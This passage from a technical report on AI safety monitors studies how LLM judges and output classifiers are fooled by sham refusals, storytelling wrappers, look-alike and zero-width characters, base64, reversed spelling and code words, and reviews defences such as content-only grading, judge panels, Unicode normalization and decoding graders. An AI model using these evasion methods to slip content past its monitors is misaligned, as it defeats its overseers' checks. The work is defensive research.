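| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Storytelling had the worst effect, tripling the HarmBench classifier's misses. There were only 50 harmful replies, so the rise in WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to 12% is five extra misses. Even if these were the only verdicts that changed, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are much harder to attribute to chance.

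The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms on them, so part of the effect may be that narrative lowers their scores in general. Llama Guard 3 instead became more cautious, and its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%.

Eiras and colleagues had a person relabel the restyled replies without knowing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for 99% of the news reports and for all the replies in the other two styles. This suggests that the harmful replies remained harmful, but a yes-or-no label can't show whether they were as harmful as before. If the rewriting model had turned a precise instruction into a vague hint, a person might still have labeled the reply harmful while a judge had better reason to let it through.

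The wrapper test avoids this problem because it keeps the original reply character for character. Any usable harmful instructions in the reply are still there, so no one has to judge the quality of a rewrite. The 2026 test also measured how often each judge contradicted its own earlier verdicts, which the 2025 test did not. But restyling is closer to what a guarded model writes when a user asks for a story, so a developer has reason to run both tests.

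Both studies used judges that are now old or were fairly small. More recent models are still sensitive to tone, at least when they judge quality. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two correct answers, then had a model rewrite one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Not counting the changes that occurred when a question was repeated, five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed 29 to 38 verdicts out of 100. GPT-4o, from 2024, changed 30.

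Those figures come from pairs in which the better answer was the clearer one, so they don't measure how often safety verdicts flip. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. Still, the figures give no reason to expect that newer judges ignore tone.

### Grading only the content

The two GPT-4o-mini rows in the first table use the same model, so the drop from 19.9% to 1.7% must come from the instructions. Both versions told the judge to assess content, and the general version even warned that a reply is unsafe if it begins with a refusal and then supplies the details. The content-only version was shorter and told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content.

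For the pineapple rule, a content-only instruction might read, "Does any part of this reply name or identify the fruit? Ignore everything else." The judge then doesn't have to decide whether the whole reply is a refusal, which is where the sham refusal misleads it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise suggest asking whether a reply contains a particular kind of harm instead of whether it is safe.

Zhou and colleagues compared only two prompts on one model, and the prompts differed in length and wording as well as in what the judge was supposed to ignore. Such differences can change a judge's verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that Claude labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone, with the same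 structure and type of role for the judge, changed the share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

Zhang had no human labels for checking which instructions were most accurate. A new prompt may lower the flip rate on harmful replies just by making the judge stricter, which would also raise false alarms. In the wrapper test, the closing lecture flipped 2.3% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on refusals under the content-only instructions, compared with 0.4% under the general ones. That increase is small compared with the improvement on the sham refusal, but an operator should measure both.

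Llama Guard 4 ran without grading instructions, so its developers would have to change its training. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six open guard models to give similar scores to different paraphrases of the same reply. This reduced the average flip rate of Llama Guard 3 8B from 44.5% to 24.7%. (They counted a reply as flipped if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict, so their rates are naturally higher than those of Zhou and colleagues.)

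The training carried over only partly to styles it hadn't included, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips fell from 58% to 37% among replies that Llama Guard 3 had confidently called unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10% among those it had confidently called safe. A small model wrote the paraphrases and checked them itself, so some may have changed the meaning. An operator could also leave the judge unchanged and paraphrase each reply before the judge reads it.

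### Repeated scoring and panels of judges

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes random errors, but most flips in the wrapper test were systematic. Suppose each harmful reply had the same 19.9% chance of flipping every time GPT-4o-mini scored it. A majority vote of three would reduce the flip rate to

3 × 0.199² − 2 × 0.199³ ≈ 10.3%

and only 0.8% of replies would flip all three times. In fact, the majority vote reduced the rate only to 18.2%, and 14.4% of replies flipped every time. Even a cautious operator who blocked a reply when any of the three runs flagged it would therefore miss those 14.4%, at three times the cost. Llama Guard 4 was more consistent still. Under the university-course wrapper, 11.9% of replies flipped all three times, almost the same as its single-run rate of 12.3%.

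The sham refusal made GPT-4o-mini's verdicts less consistent. When it judged the same replies repeatedly, the share that received conflicting verdicts rose from 0.5% to 10%. An operator could send those replies to a second judge, but would still miss harmful replies that the first judge consistently called safe.

Combining different judges is more promising. Suppose an operator blocks a reply when either GPT-4o-mini or Llama Guard 4 flags it. If their flips were independent, the sham refusal would get past both on about 0.199 × 0.083 = 1.7% of replies. If every reply that got past Llama Guard 4 also got past GPT-4o-mini, the figure would be about 8%. The false-positive rate would rise, possibly to the sum of the two judges' rates.

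Judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training shared more errors than judges built on different models, but changing the model family did not eliminate shared errors.

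Neither study was about safety, so correlations on safety verdicts could be higher or lower. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested panels on safety comparisons. Their best panel had three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its verdicts.

These results support choosing judges by their measured weaknesses instead of by company or model family. They also suggest avoiding a simple majority vote, because two judges with the same weakness can outvote one without it. On the wrappers tested, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b alone would have done better than a majority vote that included Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4o-mini with its general instructions.

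### Publishing flip rates

Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a safety score also add the wrappers to the same replies, score them again and publish the flip rate. This would also help operators choose a monitor, because a judge's ordinary accuracy doesn't show which framing it is weak against. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to such cues.

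The flip rate leaves out replies that the judge got wrong from the start, so it needs to be reported with the original miss rate. Llama Guard 4 missed 23 of the 300 harmful replies without any wrapper. The university-course wrapper caused 34 new misses and corrected one, bringing the total to 56 (18.7%). GPT-4o-mini missed 65 (21.7%) under the sham refusal.

A low flip rate is also limited evidence that a judge ignores wrappers. If a wrapper flips none of 290 verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Because the nine wrappers are public, a developer could train a judge to resist those exact sentences without making it better at ignoring others. A tester can check for this by writing new wrappers of the same types and keeping them private.

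## Rule-based normalization of characters

Better instructions can make an LLM judge less sensitive to tone, but they don't change the tokens it receives. Look-alike letters or invisible characters in a reply may break a forbidden word into fragments that the judge can't recognize. Many of these changes follow fixed rules, so a short program can reverse them before the text reaches a monitor. It is hard to do this without altering correct text, because the same characters also occur in ordinary Russian, Persian and mathematics.

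### Same shape, different tokens

Suppose a reply contains "pineapple" with three changes. The first p is one of Unicode's bold mathematical letters, the a is Cyrillic, and an invisible zero-width space sits between "pine" and "apple". A reader still sees the word "pineapple", with a slightly heavy first letter. The computer stores ten code points instead of nine, and two of the letters have different code points from the ordinary p and a.

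A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from character sequences that occur often in a large collection of text. Hardly anyone writes "pineapple" with a Cyrillic a, so the tokenizer splits that spelling into smaller pieces, perhaps "pine", the Cyrillic letter and "pple".

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) suggests that look-alike characters turn common words into rare or unknown tokens. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li et al., 2026) compared three small language models often used as classifiers and found that all three split altered words into fragments instead of marking them as unknown. Fragments are better for a monitor because they preserve the spelling, so a model can learn to read them, while an unknown token discards the letters.

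### Three repairs to one word

The table follows the altered word through a repair in three steps.

| Stage | Code points | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered word | 119849 105 110 101 8203 1072 112 112 108 101 | Bold p, zero-width space, Cyrillic a |
| After NFKC | 112 105 110 101 8203 1072 112 112 108 101 | Zero-width space, Cyrillic a |
| After deleting format characters | 112 105 110 101 1072 112 112 108 101 | Cyrillic a |
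| After mapping look-alikes | 112 105 110 101 97 112 112 108 101 | Nothing |

NFKC is one of four normalization forms in the Unicode standard. It replaces styled variants of a character, such as bold, circled and full-width letters, with the plain character. It doesn't change the Cyrillic a, which Unicode treats as a separate letter. It also keeps accents, so "pinéapple" stays as it is.

The second step deletes format characters, a Unicode category that includes the zero-width space and the invisible marks that control the direction of writing. It leaves ordinary spaces, hyphens and full stops. If the letters of "pineapple" are stored in reverse order and only a direction mark makes them display correctly, deleting the mark leaves the monitor with "elppaenip". A program therefore has to put the characters into the order a reader sees before it deletes the marks.

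The third step looks up each character in a table of look-alikes and replaces, for example, the Cyrillic a with the Latin one. It can replace only the characters listed in the table. The software developer paultendo scanned 23,317 characters in 230 fonts and reported 793 look-alikes missing from Unicode's own table in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*. Nearly half were vertical strokes from obscure scripts.

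The order of the steps matters for a few characters. The long s (ſ), which English printers used until about 1800, looks like an f, so Unicode's look-alike table turns it into f, while NFKC turns it into s. "Muſhrooms" therefore becomes "mushrooms" if NFKC runs first and "mufhrooms" if the table does. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the same developer explains that the table maps characters by what they look like, while NFKC maps them by what they are. A monitor needs to know what the characters are, so NFKC should normally run first. Mady and colleagues replace look-alikes first, but they use their own table, which can map each styled letter directly to the letter it stands for.

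None of these steps can decode base64 or work out who "the guest" is.

### Spaces, symbols and digits

Separators inserted between letters need their own rules. Bhalerao and colleagues' program for Facebook posts first joins runs of single characters, which turns "p i n e a p p l e" into "pineapple". It then deletes any symbol that fills every second position in a word, as in "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e". It can't repair irregular breaks such as "pine ap ple". If a reply has a space after every letter, joining the letters also removes the boundaries between words, so "a d d h a m" becomes "addham".

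*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normalizer that also restores censored words. It takes a list of terms that users often censor and searches for strings that have the same length and the same first and last letters as a listed term, with punctuation in between. If "pineapple" were on the list, it would change "p#######e" to "pineapple", even if the writer had censored "porcupine".

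Digits are ambiguous too. A 1 can stand for i or l, but usually it just means one. The 2022 normalizer left "Th!s" and "tex7" unrepaired. Misspellings are even harder to fix by rule. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words that differ from "like" by a single character, so a program can't choose the right one without the rest of the sentence.

### The Unicode skeleton

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, sets out a more systematic treatment of look-alikes. It is meant for names, and can catch a web address that spells "paypal" with a Cyrillic a. The method converts each string into a skeleton in five steps:

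1. Put the characters into the order in which they appear on the screen.
2. Separate accented letters into a letter and an accent (a form called NFD).
3. Delete characters that normally have no visible shape.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, one or more characters that represent everything of that shape.
5. Separate accented letters again, because step 4 may have introduced new ones.

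Two strings X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

To use this with a word list, an operator computes the skeleton of every forbidden word in advance and compares it with the skeleton of each word in the reply. The altered "pineapple" from the table above matches the plain one. "P1neapple" doesn't match, even after lowercasing, because the prototype of 1 is l, so its skeleton is "plneapple". "Pinéapple" doesn't match either, because its skeleton keeps the accent.

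Some prototypes are poor choices for producing readable text. Unicode's table replaces m with rn because the two look alike in many fonts. According to paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the chat server Ergo uses skeletons to stop people from imitating each other's nicknames, but removes the entry for m to reduce false alarms. A bug report by the programmer michaelbutler shows the same pair in a software library's look-alike data, along with w and vv.

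Such entries do little harm in a comparison, because they change both sides in the same way. Lowercase "mushroom" becomes "rnushroorn" in both the word list and the reply, so the two still match. Occasionally, different words end up with the same skeleton, as "modem" and "modern" do with "rnodern".

The same entries corrupt ordinary text in a language model's output. "Bake ham for 10 minutes" becomes "Bake harn for lO rninutes", which is harder to read than much of the transformed text that the operator wants to repair. The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", such as user names and web addresses. The warning applies even more strongly to whole sentences.

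A normalizer for language models needs a smaller table, which maps foreign look-alikes to Latin letters but leaves ordinary Latin letters and digits unchanged. paultendo publishes a table of about 613 entries for use after NFKC, compared with about 1,400 for use on raw text. Before adopting any table, it's worth running a few ordinary recipes through it to check that it doesn't change the numbers.

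### Moderation normalizers from 2022

Bitton and colleagues tested their normalizer on five hate-speech classifiers, each a language model with 125 million parameters. Other researchers had trained these classifiers on examples that people wrote to fool them. A program altered the 4,120 texts of a test set in various ways. The table gives the classifiers' average score out of 100.

| Alteration | Without repair | With repair |
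|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typing mistakes | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The program repaired almost all of the altered characters that had only one correct replacement, but recovered much less when it had to guess which spaces or full stops belonged. It had no real effect on digits and typing mistakes, which it was not designed to repair, and did not make them worse.

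People who could adapt were much harder to stop. Security testers at the company wrote 98 altered texts and could read the normalizer's code during the second half of the session. Normalization raised the average score on these texts only from 39.5 to 41.3. Bitton and colleagues say the normalizer still provides "sufficient robustness gains" against such opponents, but a gain of under two points hardly supports that. They attribute the poor result to the many texts with typing mistakes and substituted digits.

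Bhalerao and colleagues compared repair with training on altered text. They tested classifiers for "engagement bait", posts in which people beg for likes and comments, and altered every word of more than two letters in the test posts. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random bait post above a random ordinary one (0.5 for guessing).

| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts |
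|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| Trained partly on altered posts | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| Character rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.750 |

Here the rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement. But the classifiers were simple ones that averaged one list of numbers per word, and a modern language model can learn far more from altered examples. The rules also covered only five of the ten kinds of alteration.

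Repair also lets a developer handle a newly popular alteration by writing one more function instead of collecting examples and retraining the classifier. Bitton and colleagues recommend rules for changes in characters and retraining for changes in wording. Their normalizer handled about 77 texts a second on one server, whereas Lee and Ng's 2005 spam program handled 240 characters a second. The normalizer is faster because it leaves out anything that requires understanding words.

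### Look-alikes in detectors of AI writing

The newer measurements come from detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Creanga and Dinu replaced letters in machine-written English with look-alikes. When they replaced 5% of the characters, or about 15 letters per text, the detector took 13% of the texts for human writing. At 20%, it took 41% of them for human writing, and further replacements made no difference. NFKC left the 41% unchanged, as expected, because it does not convert letters from other scripts to Latin ones. Mapping common look-alikes back to Latin letters reduced it to 2%.

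The low figure shows that a table can reverse the substitutions it lists. It is weak evidence about rarer characters, because the test also used common look-alikes. The detector also performed poorly. At the threshold used, it labeled 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written, and Creanga and Dinu found no threshold that worked well.

They also tried a second detector, which extracts the verbs from a text and analyzes the sequence of events. With 30% of the characters replaced, about 70% of the extracted verbs changed. The extraction software usually reported no error, so an operator would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

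A detector can limit the damage from characters that a normalization table misses. Many statistical detectors average a score over all tokens, so a few very strange tokens can outweigh the rest of the text. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, limited each token's influence. At a 5% false-positive rate, this raised one detector's detection rate on a public benchmark by a median of 2.1 or 4.3 percentage points, depending on how they set the limit. The method suits only detectors that combine separate token scores in this way.

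### Normalizing before training or when scoring

A developer can normalize the texts a classifier learns from, the texts it later scores, or both. Mady and colleagues tested these three options, and no normalization, on RAID, a benchmark that includes each text in its original form and in versions with different alterations. The table shows the share of machine-written texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

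| | Scoring raw text | Scoring normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Trained on normalized text | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Two of the twelve alterations account for almost all the differences. When the model trained on normalized text scored raw text, it detected 11.05% of texts with look-alike characters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. The model trained on raw text detected 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalizing the text before scoring raised both to 96.98%, the same rate as for unaltered text.

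The failure occurred because the training data did not contain the altered characters, so the model could not learn to handle them. Normalization had turned the copies with look-alike characters, zero-width spaces and extra white space back into the originals, and the software then discarded them as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%.

Mady and colleagues conclude that developers should train on raw text and normalize only when scoring. Normalizing at scoring time helped in all four of their comparisons, two of which included extra hand-made features, so the evidence for it is strong. The evidence for training on raw text is weaker when scoring includes normalization. Without the extra features, the difference between training on raw and normalized text is about two percentage points, based on one training run each, while three runs of the same set-up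 with different random seeds were up to 10.7 points apart.

The altered examples are still worth keeping in the classifier's training data, because a reply may contain a look-alike character that the normalization table lacks. If the classifier was trained on raw text, that text at least included similar characters.

Normalizing before scoring made no measurable difference on two other English test collections, which contained no altered characters. This suggests that normalizing doesn't add false alarms in English. But the pipeline also deletes accents and converts Cyrillic and Greek letters to Latin, and English tests can't measure how this affects other languages.

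Normalization is harder for a streaming output monitor because the reply is still growing. An accent may arrive after its letter, and a pattern of inserted spaces becomes clear only after several letters. The software has to reprocess the last few characters whenever new text arrives, or hold them back until it can repair them.

We can only infer how far these results apply to safety monitors. Detectors of AI writing rely on statistical patterns in the choice of tokens, which altered letters destroy directly. A safety classifier relies on meaning, which a large language model can often recover from fragments, so repairing the characters may help less. The hate-speech tests are closer to safety monitoring, but they used classifiers that are tiny by current standards. In all these tests, people or programs altered finished texts, so the results don't show how reliably a guarded model would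 write such characters itself. An operator can measure how much repair helps a particular guard model by scoring the same altered replies with and without it.

### Correct text that the repair damages

The Russian word for pineapple is "ананас". If a table replaces the Cyrillic а and с with Latin letters but has no entry for н, the normalizer turns this correctly spelled forbidden word into transformed text that mixes two alphabets. Replacing Greek letters can corrupt even English text, as when "α particle" in a physics lesson becomes "a particle".

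One remedy is to map look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. Under the Unicode Consortium's test, a word mixes scripts if no single script includes all of its characters. "Pineapple" with one Cyrillic letter mixes scripts, so the normalizer replaces that letter with its Latin look-alike. The word "ананас" is entirely Cyrillic, so the normalizer leaves it unchanged.

The rule misses an English word such as "scope" when it is written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, and it wrongly flags "Toys-Я-Us", which mixes scripts for fun. Flagging every word that could be a look-alike in another script doesn't solve the problem, because this catches many legitimate words in both Latin and Cyrillic, as the Unicode Consortium notes.

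Invisible characters can change meaning too. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without this character, and the first part of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala looks wrong if a program removes the related zero-width joiner. Some emoji also depend on the joiner. The woman cook emoji consists of a woman, a joiner and a frying pan, and without the joiner the woman and the pan appear side by side.

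A careful normalizer can keep joiners where they have a function. The Unicode Consortium's rules permit them between certain letters of connected scripts such as Arabic, and next to the mark that suppresses a vowel in many Indian scripts. Joiners have no function in "pineapple", so the normalizer can delete them there. The rules permit more joiners than some languages need. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, and most of the other permitted Tamil sequences look the same with or without it.

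Removing accents creates false alarms of another kind. In Spanish, "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus), which a filter for crude language might block.

NFKC can also change quantities. It turns x² into x2 and 1½ into 11⁄2, so one and a half cups in a recipe becomes eleven halves. The designers of the programming language Rust chose a milder form, NFC, for the names in programs. According to paultendo, they did so because mathematicians want to use both shapes of the Greek letter pi in one program, and NFKC would merge them.

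A normalizer that works well can also do harm. Bhalerao and colleagues point out that some people alter their spelling to protect themselves from surveillance or repressive governments. They urge users of their program to examine the ethics of the application first.

### Scoring the original as well

Since any useful set of rules will damage some correct text, a monitor should score both the original reply, x, and the normalized copy, N(x). With s for the monitor's score and τ for the threshold, the decision is

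flag the reply if max(s(x), s(N(x))) > τ

In an invented example, the monitor's threshold is 0.80. The altered English "pineapple" might score 0.20 before repair and 0.95 after, while the Russian "ананас" might score 0.95 before repair and 0.20 after, because the repair mixes Latin letters into it. The monitor catches both replies by checking both scores, and would miss one if it used only one of the scores.

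As with a pair of judges, the second score can add false alarms, so an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms may have to raise the threshold slightly.

The extra computation is modest for English. If normalization leaves a reply unchanged, both scores would be the same, so the monitor can skip the second. The software can ignore trivial differences, such as curly versus straight quotation marks, when deciding whether a reply has changed. For languages whose text the rules often alter, the monitor will run twice on many replies.

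The normalized copy is for the monitor only. The user should receive the original, with its joiners, accents and fractions intact. Anyone who reviews a blocked reply should also receive the original, because a reviewer who sees only the normalized copy can't tell whether the forbidden word was in the reply or the normalizer introduced it.

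## Normalization by decoding, paraphrasing and reading the rendered text

Character rules can't decode base64, translate French or recognize that "pine ap ple" is one word. A normalizer trained to interpret text can do more, but it requires more computation and introduces new kinds of mistakes. Four designs are in use or under study.

| Design | What it can recover | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
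| A language model decodes or translates the reply | "cGluZWFwcGxl" becomes "pineapple" | Codes for which it has no key |
| A language model paraphrases the reply | Rhyming couplets about the fruit become a plain sentence | Code words, which a paraphrase keeps |
| A spelling model repairs each word | "pienapple" becomes "pineapple" | Words outside its vocabulary |
| Software draws the reply and a vision model reads the picture | A word written downwards becomes "pineapple" | Encodings, which look the same on the screen |

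### Decoding a reply into plain English

The simplest decoders are ordinary programs. *DecipherGuard* (2025) detects a prompt's language or encoding, decodes base64, translates Zulu, leaves English unchanged and passes the result to a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) also decodes base64 before classification, because its classifier uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the embeddings of encoded harmful prompts are similar to those of harmless text. Such programs are fast and exact, but they handle only the schemes they were written for. Both systems check prompts, so their results are only indirect evidence about how well decoding works for checking replies.

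A language model can also decode a scheme that the user has just invented, provided it learns what the scheme is. The best-documented example is the grader that Sharma and colleagues used in their 2025 evaluation of constitutional classifiers. It worked as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's prompt, without the reply. It decides whether the prompt is likely to produce anything other than plain English, and writes instructions for undoing the disguise.
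2. In a separate call, a model receives those instructions and the reply, without the prompt. It rewrites the reply in plain English.
3. A grader compares the rewritten reply with a list of topics that an unrestricted model's answers usually cover.
4. Another call decides whether the reply really answers the forbidden question.

Suppose the prompt is a request for a pizza recipe with every word spelled backwards and pineapple called "the guest". The decoding instructions would be to reverse each word and then replace "the guest" with "pineapple". The reply "ddA eht tseug" becomes "Add the guest" and then "Add pineapple". The instructions have to list every substitution because the decoding model is not given the prompt.

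Most of the wording in the two decoding prompts limits the model to decoding. It must not add, remove, summarize or correct anything, and it must keep technical terms. The ban on corrections matters because the user receives the guarded model's mistakes along with the rest of the answer. If the decoder fixed a garbled step, the grader would credit the attack with information that the user never got.

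The model must also leave plain English unchanged, since the instructions are only a guess about how the guarded model will respond. In a worked example in the prompt, the instructions are to reverse every word, but the guarded model has refused in ordinary English, so reversing the words of its refusal would make it unreadable.

### What an evaluation misses without decoding

A grader that searches for key phrases finds none in a base64 reply, so it records a failed attack even though the user can easily decode the answer.

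The error can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts produce 40 harmful replies in plain English and 60 in base64. Monitor A catches all the plain ones and none of the encoded ones. Monitor B catches half of each.

| | Harmful replies that get through | True success rate | Rate measured without decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 60 encoded | 6% | 0% |
| Monitor B | 20 plain, 30 encoded | 5% | 2% |

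Monitor A is the worse of the two, but it looks perfect because the grader can't read the encoding either. When both miss the same reply, the evaluation counts A as correct.

The same problem can affect the test set. If the software that discards failed jailbreak prompts can't read encoded answers, it will throw out the prompts that best test an output monitor.

### From a grader to a monitor

The decoding grader ran on finished replies, but a live monitor would have to do the same work while a user waits. The decoding instructions depend only on the prompt, so a model can write them before the reply begins. The model also decides whether decoding is necessary, which would let the operator skip it for most conversations. That decision will sometimes be wrong, especially when a prompt sets up a disguise through a riddle or a story.

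*ReCAST* (2026), a paper on detecting risky Chinese text messages, notes that large language models can often restore disguised phrases but are too slow and costly to run on every message a high-volume service handles. It instead trains a small model to find the disguised part of a message, name the type of disguise and restore the text. It then trains the same model further to classify messages by risk. The model takes about as long to run as an ordinary classifier of the same size, and the paper reports large improvements on disguised messages.

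This approach uses normalization in training by having the model practise recovering the words, whereas ordinary augmentation provides only a label such as "harmful". A reviewer who needs to know what a blocked message says will still want the restored text as well as the verdict.

### Paraphrase and back-translation

A decoder changes the form of a text but keeps its wording as far as possible. A paraphraser also changes the wording, which can remove an odd style or a carefully chosen phrase that misleads a classifier. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) puts three rewriters in front of a text classifier: one paraphrases, one summarizes, and one translates each sentence into another language and back. A vote then combines the classifier's outputs for the different versions.

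A paraphraser might reduce a bedtime story about a pizza and its favourite fruit to "Put pineapple on the pizza", which is easier to judge. A sham refusal is harder to remove, because a faithful paraphraser keeps it as part of the reply, and a less faithful one may keep only the refusal and drop the recipe. Code words survive all three rewriters. For example, "the guest" becomes "l'invité" in French and is translated back as "the guest".

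Summarizing is the riskiest of the three for an output monitor because it can remove the details that break a rule. "Bake the ham and pineapple for 12 minutes" could become "a recipe for pizza", which is allowed. A classifier of film reviews doesn't need such details, since a summary usually keeps the reviewer's opinion, but a monitor for dangerous instructions does.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) uses "backtranslation" in a different sense. A model reads the reply and infers a prompt that could have led to it. The guarded model then receives the inferred prompt, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. Suppose a crossword clue gets a chatbot to write "pineapple". The inferred prompt might be "Name the spiky fruit with a leafy crown", which is plainer than the clue, so a chatbot trained to follow the rule is more likely to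 refuse it.

This method removes the disguise from a request by having a model guess the prompt from the reply. In tests with Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, it made little difference which model did the guessing, and the quality of ordinary replies dropped only slightly. But the method relies on the guarded model to refuse the plain version of the request, so it can't block anything that model would answer when asked directly. If the reply is in code, the guessing model has to decode it first.

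### Repairing words one at a time

Misspellings can be handled with a simpler method. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a small word recognizer in front of a classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters between them in no particular order, so "pienapple" and "pineapple" have the same representation. The recognizer reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position, so context can help when a misspelling fits several words.

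They tested it with BERT, a 2018 language model, which had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A program searched for the single letter change that would most reduce BERT's accuracy.

| System | Original reviews | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Trained on altered reviews that fooled it | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Recognizer, with a larger recognizer as backup | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
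| Recognizer, with unknown words replaced by "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The two recognizers in the table handle unknown words differently. Consulting the larger recognizer gave fewer wrong words, 6.9% against 10.6%, but replacing the unknown word with "a" protected the classifier slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, their term for the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling the same word. Fewer outputs give the attacker fewer chances to find one that the classifier gets wrong. For BERT, 100 misspellings led to about 15 different outputs with the larger recognizer and 11 with "a".

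Replacing unrecognized words with a neutral word is a poor choice for a safety monitor. If the recognizer doesn't know "ananas", it turns "Add ham and ananas" into "Add ham and a", which removes the name of the forbidden fruit. The names of dangerous chemicals could be lost the same way, because they are also rare words. In the 2019 study, the neutral word also lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% in a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it replaced correctly spelled names.

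### Robust encodings

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) sorted the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters. They replaced each word, and every misspelling of it, with one representative of its cluster rather than trying to recover the correct word. The classifier receives only these representatives, both in training and in use. If all the misspellings of a sentence map to the same representatives, none of them can change the classification.

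The design has to balance stability, which means putting a word and its misspellings in the same cluster, against fidelity, which means keeping different words distinguishable. Putting the whole dictionary in one cluster would be perfectly stable but would make the classifier useless. Separate clusters for each word would preserve every distinction, but a typo such as "aet" could come from either "at" or "abet". Jones and colleagues assign it to "at", the more frequent word.

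One way to form clusters is to merge all words that share a possible typo, directly or through other words. This would merge "ham" and "him", since either can lose its middle letter and become "hm". It also merges "at" and "about", because both share typos with "abet". A second method allows some typos to be ambiguous if that keeps common words apart, and it performed better.

On average over six language tasks, BERT with the better clusters got 76.1% right on ordinary text, compared with 86.2% for BERT alone. With the clusters, accuracy was still 71.3% when an attacker could make the worst possible change to every word by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping one letter inside it. That figure is guaranteed because the permitted misspellings lead to so few sequences of representatives that a computer can check them all, even though the short sentence "the movie was miserable" has more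 than 430 million such misspellings. The word recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues fell to 35.3% in the same setting, but the attack was only a limited search, so its true worst case may be lower.

The guarantee covers only the listed kinds of typo. Replacing a letter with a digit isn't one of them, so "p1neapple" would count as an unknown word and leave a blank. The loss of ten percentage points on ordinary text is also large for a monitor that reads mostly harmless replies. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and larger ones can read many misspellings without help.

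*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, combines simple repairs with a model that tolerates some errors. It changes digits used as letters back into letters but leaves web addresses and real numbers alone. It doesn't restore missing accents, because the repair would be guesswork and the model can classify text without them. Like the two base64 decoders, it was tested on prompts. The test applied six kinds of alteration to 520 prompts and measured accuracy and the flip rate, both with and without repair.

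### Reading the reply as a picture

A monitor can also check the text as it appears on a screen. Software draws the reply in a fixed font, and then either a character recognizer turns the picture back into text for an ordinary monitor, or a vision-language model judges the picture directly. Zero-width spaces disappear because they have no shape. A Cyrillic а looks like a Latin a, so it doesn't have to be listed in a table of lookalike characters. A word written downwards appears as a column of letters, which the recognizer or model can at least detect as a column.

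The rendered image has to match what the user sees. A column of letters may line up in a fixed-width font but not in another. If the chat window turns certain symbols into bold text or tables, the monitor's software must do the same.

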